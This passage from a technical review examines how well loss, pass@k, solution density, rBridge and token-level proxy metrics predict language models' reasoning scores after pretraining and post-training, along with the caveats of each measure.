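Scores taken just before reinforcement learning can mislead in the same way as loss. Aphale and Liu fine-tuned copies of a 3-billion-parameter coding model for different lengths of time. The copies that did better on the first attempt tended to do worse after reinforcement learning, and the best pass@10 reached fell from 81% to 48% as fine-tuning got longer. The outputs had lost their variety, so the model resembled model A in the example. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, also found that high scores after fine-tuning may not carry over to reinforcement learning. *TailSFT* (2026), which builds on their work, reports that loss on held-out examples and pass@k with a large k were better predictors.

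Some fine-tuning is still necessary. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) reports no significant correlation between accuracy before and after reinforcement learning, but fine-tuning on eight corrupted examples that taught only the form of an answer raised the final accuracy from 35% to 69%. A second chess study, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026), used a 7-billion-parameter model and found that several measures taken after fine-tuning, including scores and reasoning quality, did predict the final result. Which measure predicts the final result therefore seems to depend on how the models differ.

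Models that score alike after fine-tuning can also diverge with further training. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, made six versions of a model that differed only in the last 500 million tokens of pretraining, at most 1% of the total. After identical fine-tuning, the versions scored within about one point of each other on instruction following, refusals and general capability. Their results then differed widely after further training, both with reinforcement learning and with a method that learns from preferred answers.

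A more direct approach is to give each candidate a little of the training it will later receive. *No Second Run* (2026) recommends a small amount of fine-tuning for every saved copy, because fine-tuning changes how the copies rank. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) predicts which problems a new reinforcement-learning run will fix. On one base model, the gains of a single copy that had already been post-trained had a correlation of 0.37 with the gains of a new run, compared with 0.28 for the best signal from the base model.

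Another candidate is solution density, the share of small random changes to a model's parameters that make it better at a task. If many small changes improve a model, post-training should find one easily. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) tried 1,000 such changes on each of several Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and found that improvements were more common in larger models. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), a similar search with 300 random changes improved GSM8K performance in 12 of 18 models.

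Researchers disagree about what solution density measures. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) added a random bias to the scores from which a model calculates its token probabilities, without changing its parameters. On most reasoning tasks, this worked at least as well as changing all the parameters. They attribute the gains to more varied outputs, followed by selection and voting. If they are right, solution density may largely measure the same thing as pass@k, which is whether correct answers are among the outputs a model can easily produce.

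## Measuring loss on worked solutions instead of web text

Web loss averages over text that mostly requires no reasoning, so when it fails to predict reasoning, the cause may be the choice of text rather than loss itself. Researchers have tested this by measuring loss on text closer to the ability they want to predict, such as mathematics papers or step-by-step solutions written by stronger models. For base models, loss on such text is a much better predictor than web loss. It does not seem to rank models well after post-training, where combinations of other measurements have worked better.

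### Matching the text to the ability

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, compared 31 public models that differed in size, tokenizer, training data and sometimes architecture. They sorted 12 benchmarks into three abilities and chose recent text to match each one. They measured loss in bits per character and gave every model the same amount of context. They also tried two deliberate mismatches, the last two rows here:

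| Ability | Text used for the loss | Pearson correlation with average score | Typical error of a straight-line fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | Web pages | −0.935 | 1.9 points |
| Programming | GitHub code | −0.937 | 4.0 points |
| Maths | Mathematics papers | −0.953 | 3.1 points |
| Maths | Web pages | −0.623 | 8.9 points |
| Knowledge and common sense | Python code | −0.826 | 3.0 points |

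Loss on mathematics papers accounts for about 91% of the variation in maths scores, while loss on web pages accounts for only 39%. The invented models A and B from the discussion of averages illustrate why it helps to measure loss on text that resembles the task. Model A had the lower average loss because only 1% of tokens needed an inference. If 20% did, A's average would be 2.20 and B's would be 1.92. B would have the lower average whenever the share exceeded about 1.3%.

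When a task combines abilities, loss predicts scores better if it is measured on a mixture of the relevant kinds of text. When models solved GSM8K problems by writing short programs, their scores had a correlation of −0.929 with loss on a mixture of Python code and mathematics papers. The correlation was below 0.8 in magnitude when loss was measured on either the code or the papers alone.

The strong correlations do not prove that loss on mathematics papers measures reasoning. Research papers have little in common with school word problems, and a low loss on them may mainly reflect a model's size and how much mathematics it trained on. The models also differed widely in ability, which makes a strong correlation more likely. On GSM8K alone the correlation was −0.922, but scores predicted from loss were typically off by 6.8 points, which is too much to tell which of two similar models is better.

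Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, found no clear correlation when they plotted several newer programming models in the same way. Some models often failed to give answers in a usable format. StarCoder2-3B, for example, left 136 answers empty on a Python benchmark. They therefore trained each model briefly on 4,995 correctly formatted examples, after which StarCoder2-3B left only one answer empty. They also used a broader set of benchmarks, which included repairing and explaining code. The logarithm of the average score then had a correlation of −0.956 with loss on recent GitHub code. Because they both added the format training and changed the benchmarks, it is unclear how much each contributed to this correlation.

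A straight line between loss and the logarithm of the score means that

score = A · exp(−b · loss)

where A and b are constants. This has the same shape as the p^k rule for exact-match answers. Over a narrow range of loss, such a curve looks almost straight, which is how Xuyang and colleagues explain the earlier linear result.

### rBridge: loss on a strong model's reasoning

Forecasters who use answer loss in two steps already measure loss on the benchmark itself. The answer key, however, may contain only a short answer, or a solution written in a style unlike ordinary text. Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, replaced it with reasoning written by a strong model. Their method, rBridge, uses a small model's loss on this reasoning to predict a much larger model's score:

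1. Have a strong model solve each problem step by step. Keep the reasoning and discard the final answer.
2. Run the small model over the reasoning and record its loss, −ln p, on each token.
3. Give each token a weight w, the probability that the strong model assigned to it. If the two tokenizers split the text differently, average the strong model's probabilities over the letters in the small model's token.
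4. Rescale the weights to run from 0 to 1, using (w − lowest w) ÷ (highest w − lowest w).
5. Multiply each token's loss by its weight and take the average over all tokens.

The weights are meant to separate steps that the problem dictates from choices of phrasing. Suppose that the reasoning contains the three tokens "Thus", "36" and "apples", and compare two small models, P and Q (the numbers are invented):

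| Token | Strong model's probability | Rescaled weight | Loss of P | Loss of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thus | 0.40 | 0 | 3.00 | 4.61 |
| 36 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| apples | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Plain average | | | 1.69 | 2.00 |
| rBridge average | | | 0.58 | 0.35 |

P has the lower unweighted loss because it predicts "Thus" better, but Q has the lower weighted loss because it predicts the number better.

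A strong model's confidence in a token is an imperfect sign of how much the token matters to the reasoning. The model also gives a probability near 1 to trivial tokens, such as the second half of a common word, and it may divide its probability among several tokens where a solution could take several routes. rBridge then gives little weight to the choice of route, although that choice may be the hardest part of the problem.

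### How well a small model predicts a large one

Koh and colleagues tested the method on OLMo 2 models with 1, 13 and 32 billion parameters. They saved copies at intervals between 250 billion and 3.75 trillion training tokens, then fitted curves that related measurements on the smallest model to the scores of a larger one after the same amount of training. The averages over six benchmarks, including GSM8K, for predicting the 13-billion-parameter model were:

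| Measurement on the 1-billion-parameter model | Variation explained (R²) | Average error on held-out points |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the benchmark | 0.304 | 3.7 points |
| Loss on the benchmark's own answers | 0.485 | 5.2 points |
| Plain loss on the strong model's reasoning | 0.867 | 1.5 points |
| rBridge | 0.874 | 1.4 points |

Nearly all the improvement comes from changing the text rather than from the weights. For the 32-billion-parameter model, R² was 0.820 without the weights and 0.826 with them. The new text helped most on ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA, whose answer keys contain no reasoning. On GSM8K, whose answer key contains worked solutions, plain loss on those solutions already gave an R² of 0.853.

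These figures are weaker evidence than they seem because the points for each model size come from a single data mixture. Any quantity that changes steadily during training, such as web loss, would then correlate with the larger model's score. The comparison omits web loss, so the experiment shows that a strong model's reasoning is better text for measuring loss than a bare answer key, but not that it is better than web text.

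A harder test is whether a fitted curve still works when the training data change. The researchers trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on a second data mixture and used curves fitted to the first mixture to predict the larger model's scores. rBridge predicted a GSM8K score of 8.2%, and the actual score was 8.3%. Its prediction for CommonsenseQA was almost 10 points too high. rBridge correctly predicted which mixture was better on all five benchmarks tested, and plain loss on the same reasoning did so on four, but one pair of mixtures is too few to establish a difference between the two methods.

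The researchers also used models of under 100 million parameters to rank the 25 DataDecide corpora. rBridge needed at least 100 times less computation than the other measures to rank them equally well for a target model of 1.2 billion parameters. The researchers used ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA for this test because models of the target size were too weak for harder reasoning benchmarks.

### Entropy, rank and top-k accuracy

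Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, kept the worked solutions but added measurements other than loss. They ran each model over solutions written by stronger models and recorded ten quantities at each of the last 1,000 tokens. Suppose that the next word in a solution is "multiply", and the model gives "add" a probability of 0.5, "multiply" 0.3 and "divide" 0.2. Some of the measurements would be:

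| Measurement | Value |
|---|---|
| Loss on "multiply" | 1.20 nats |
| Rank of "multiply" among the model's predictions | 2 |
| Top-1 accuracy (is it the first choice?) | 0 |
| Top-2 accuracy (is it among the first two?) | 1 |
| Entropy (how spread out the predictions are) | 1.03 nats |

They then averaged each quantity m over the tokens with eight different weightings w:

metric = (sum of w · m) ÷ (sum of w)

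For example, one weighting emphasises rare tokens and another tokens where the model is uncertain. Combining the ten quantities with the eight weightings gives 80 metrics, all from one pass over each solution.

The main test ranked 18 post-trained reasoning models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on six hard benchmarks in competition maths, science, programming and professional knowledge. In each round, the researchers fitted a ranking formula to scores on four of the benchmarks, using 60% of the models, and then ranked all 18 on the other two. The average Spearman correlations with the true scores were:

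| Basis for the ranking | Correlation |
|---|---|
| rBridge | 0.33 |
| Cross-entropy loss | 0.36 |
| One metric | 0.54 |
| Three metrics combined | 0.78 |
| All 80 metrics in a linear formula | 0.81 |

### Which loss gave 0.36

The loss in that table is web loss, measured on 10 million tokens of FineWeb. The gap between 0.36 and 0.81 has several possible causes, because the better method used different text and different measurements, and the researchers fitted it to benchmark scores, which they didn't do with web loss. We therefore can't conclude from these two numbers alone that loss on the right text would predict reasoning poorly.

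The same paper's appendix compares the two losses more directly. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, plain loss on the expert solutions had a correlation of −0.27 with accuracy, compared with −0.52 for web loss. Changing only the text therefore did not help on this benchmark. With 18 models, the gap between the two correlations could easily be chance, but neither loss ranked the models well.

This seems to conflict with the results for mathematics papers and rBridge, but those experiments measured loss on base models. Huang and colleagues left out fine-tuned models because fine-tuning stops a model from being a general predictor of text. Different post-training recipes can also give models different styles and levels of confidence, which affect their loss on someone else's solution even if their problem-solving ability is unchanged.

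The correlation of 0.81 may overstate how well the metrics predict reasoning. The researchers fitted a linear formula with 80 inputs to about 11 models, so its weights could partly encode which of those models are strong. The same models were also among the 18 that the formula later ranked. Ranking only models left out of the fitting would be a stricter test. When the researchers fitted the formula using only one benchmark, the correlation fell to between 0.36 and 0.70, depending on the share of models available.

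### Ranking corpora and forecasting a training run

Patel and colleagues also used the 25 DataDecide corpora. Their best metric was top-5 accuracy with extra weight on common tokens. It predicted the better of two corpora more than 85% of the time when measured on tiny models that took about a hundred-thousandth of the target model's computation. Ranking corpora by small models' benchmark scores took about 10,000 times as much computation to reach the same accuracy.

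Benchmark scores are a weak baseline at that size because tiny models score close to chance. The researchers also picked the best of 80 metrics after the fact, which makes the result look better than it is. They describe DataDecide's multiple-choice tests as non-reasoning tasks, so the results don't show that the method can choose training data for multi-step maths.

To forecast accuracy within a training run, they fitted curves relating each measurement to benchmark accuracy, using checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B from the first 80,000 steps. They then tested the curves on the final model, which had about 18 times as much training. The average error over ten benchmarks was 2.4 points for the expert-solution metrics, 5.9 for web loss and 5.5 for a curve based on training compute alone.

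The new metrics had the smallest error on only five of the ten benchmarks. Their error on HellaSwag was 0.3 points, compared with 9.4 for web loss, but on ARC-Easy it was 4.9, compared with 0.1 for web loss. These benchmarks again mostly test knowledge and common sense. A real forecast would also have to predict the metric's value in the final model. In a separate test on the six reasoning benchmarks, the researchers extrapolated the metrics to about four times the computation, with an average error of 3% of their range, but did not forecast accuracy on those benchmarks.

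### Style, contamination and alternative solutions

Loss on a solution depends partly on whether a model writes like the solution's author. Koh and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the reasoning and found no meaningful difference when they tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 2.5 Pro. But they compared copies of similar base models, which would all differ from the author's style by about the same amount. Style matters more when the models come from different developers. In the ranking of 18 reasoning models, one of the three expert models and half of the candidates were from the Qwen3 family. Averaging over the three experts reduces any advantage this gave the Qwen3 candidates but may not remove it.

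Contamination, the presence of test material in the training data, affects the two kinds of text differently. Huang and colleagues measured loss on papers published after most of the models' training data had been collected. A model that had trained on benchmark problems would therefore depart from the trend, scoring higher without a matching fall in loss. Three Qwen models departed from it in this way. These models also assigned suspiciously high probabilities to the least predictable tokens in GSM8K and MATH problems, and the researchers left them out of the reported maths correlations.

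If the loss is measured on solutions to the benchmark problems, comparing it with the score may not reveal that a model has memorised them. Memorisation may both raise the score and lower the loss, so the two would still agree while exaggerating the model's ability. Using new problems is the safest remedy.

A problem can also have several valid solutions. Suppose a strong model solves a problem by algebra 90% of the time and by drawing a diagram 10% of the time. If the reference solution begins with a diagram, the model's loss at that choice is 2.30. A weaker model that chooses between the two at random has a loss of 0.69. This penalty applies only where the routes divide, because the model then sees the reference solution's choice and can predict what follows. rBridge's weights reduce the penalty further if the model that wrote the reference solution also split its probability between the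 routes. Top-5 accuracy removes it if both choices are among the evaluated model's five most likely tokens.

Seeing the reference solution also makes the task easier. At every token, the model receives all the earlier steps, so a model that would have made a mistake at the second step can still predict the tenth. These measurements test whether a model can follow a solution, which is related to but different from finding one. Koh and colleagues did not remove incorrect reasoning from their data, and reported that removing it made little difference in preliminary experiments.

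### Confident mistakes and the limits of an average

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that a near-perfect loss on an answer does not guarantee that the answer is right. The theorem is about transformers that copy strings of zeros and ones. If a transformer can copy ever longer beginnings of some infinite string correctly and with complete certainty, then for every sufficiently large length there is another string of that length that it copies wrongly, and its loss on those strings approaches zero as they get longer.

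The second string is the first with one bit changed. One bit is such a small part of a long input that changing it hardly affects the transformer's predictions, so the transformer writes out the original string and gets the changed bit wrong. The loss averages this mistake over the whole string. If the model gave the correct bit a probability of one in a million, the mistake would add 13.8 nats to the total loss, but only 0.0014 to the average over 10,000 bits.

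The proof assumes a decoder-only transformer (the usual kind for language models) that has a common type of position encoding and always outputs its most likely token. It also assumes that every probability stays above some fixed minimum, so one mistake can't make the loss infinite. The theorem shows that such failures exist, but not how often they occur on real problems. The result doesn't depend much on the formula for loss, because one decisive mistake can leave any average over many tokens almost unchanged. In the example, top-1 accuracy would still be 99.99%, so the metrics on expert solutions have the same weakness.

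Confidence can mislead even when there is only one token to predict. For a yes-or-no question, suppose that a model is right with frequency a and always gives its chosen answer the probability c. Its loss is

loss = −a · ln c − (1 − a) · ln(1 − c)

A model that is right 70% of the time with a confidence of 0.70 has a loss of 0.61. One that is right 80% of the time with a confidence of 0.99 has a higher loss, 0.93, because confident mistakes add so much to the loss. At that confidence, it would need to be right about 87% of the time to match the first model's loss. This may help explain why loss was so poor at ranking the post-trained models, since a change in confidence can alter the loss without changing which answer a model gives the highest probability.

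Veličković and colleagues saw the effect when they trained a transformer to decide whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Among copies saved during training, those with lower loss tended to be more accurate on strings of familiar length, and the correlation between loss and accuracy was −0.94. On 128-bit strings, eight times as long as the longest in training, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the highest losses.
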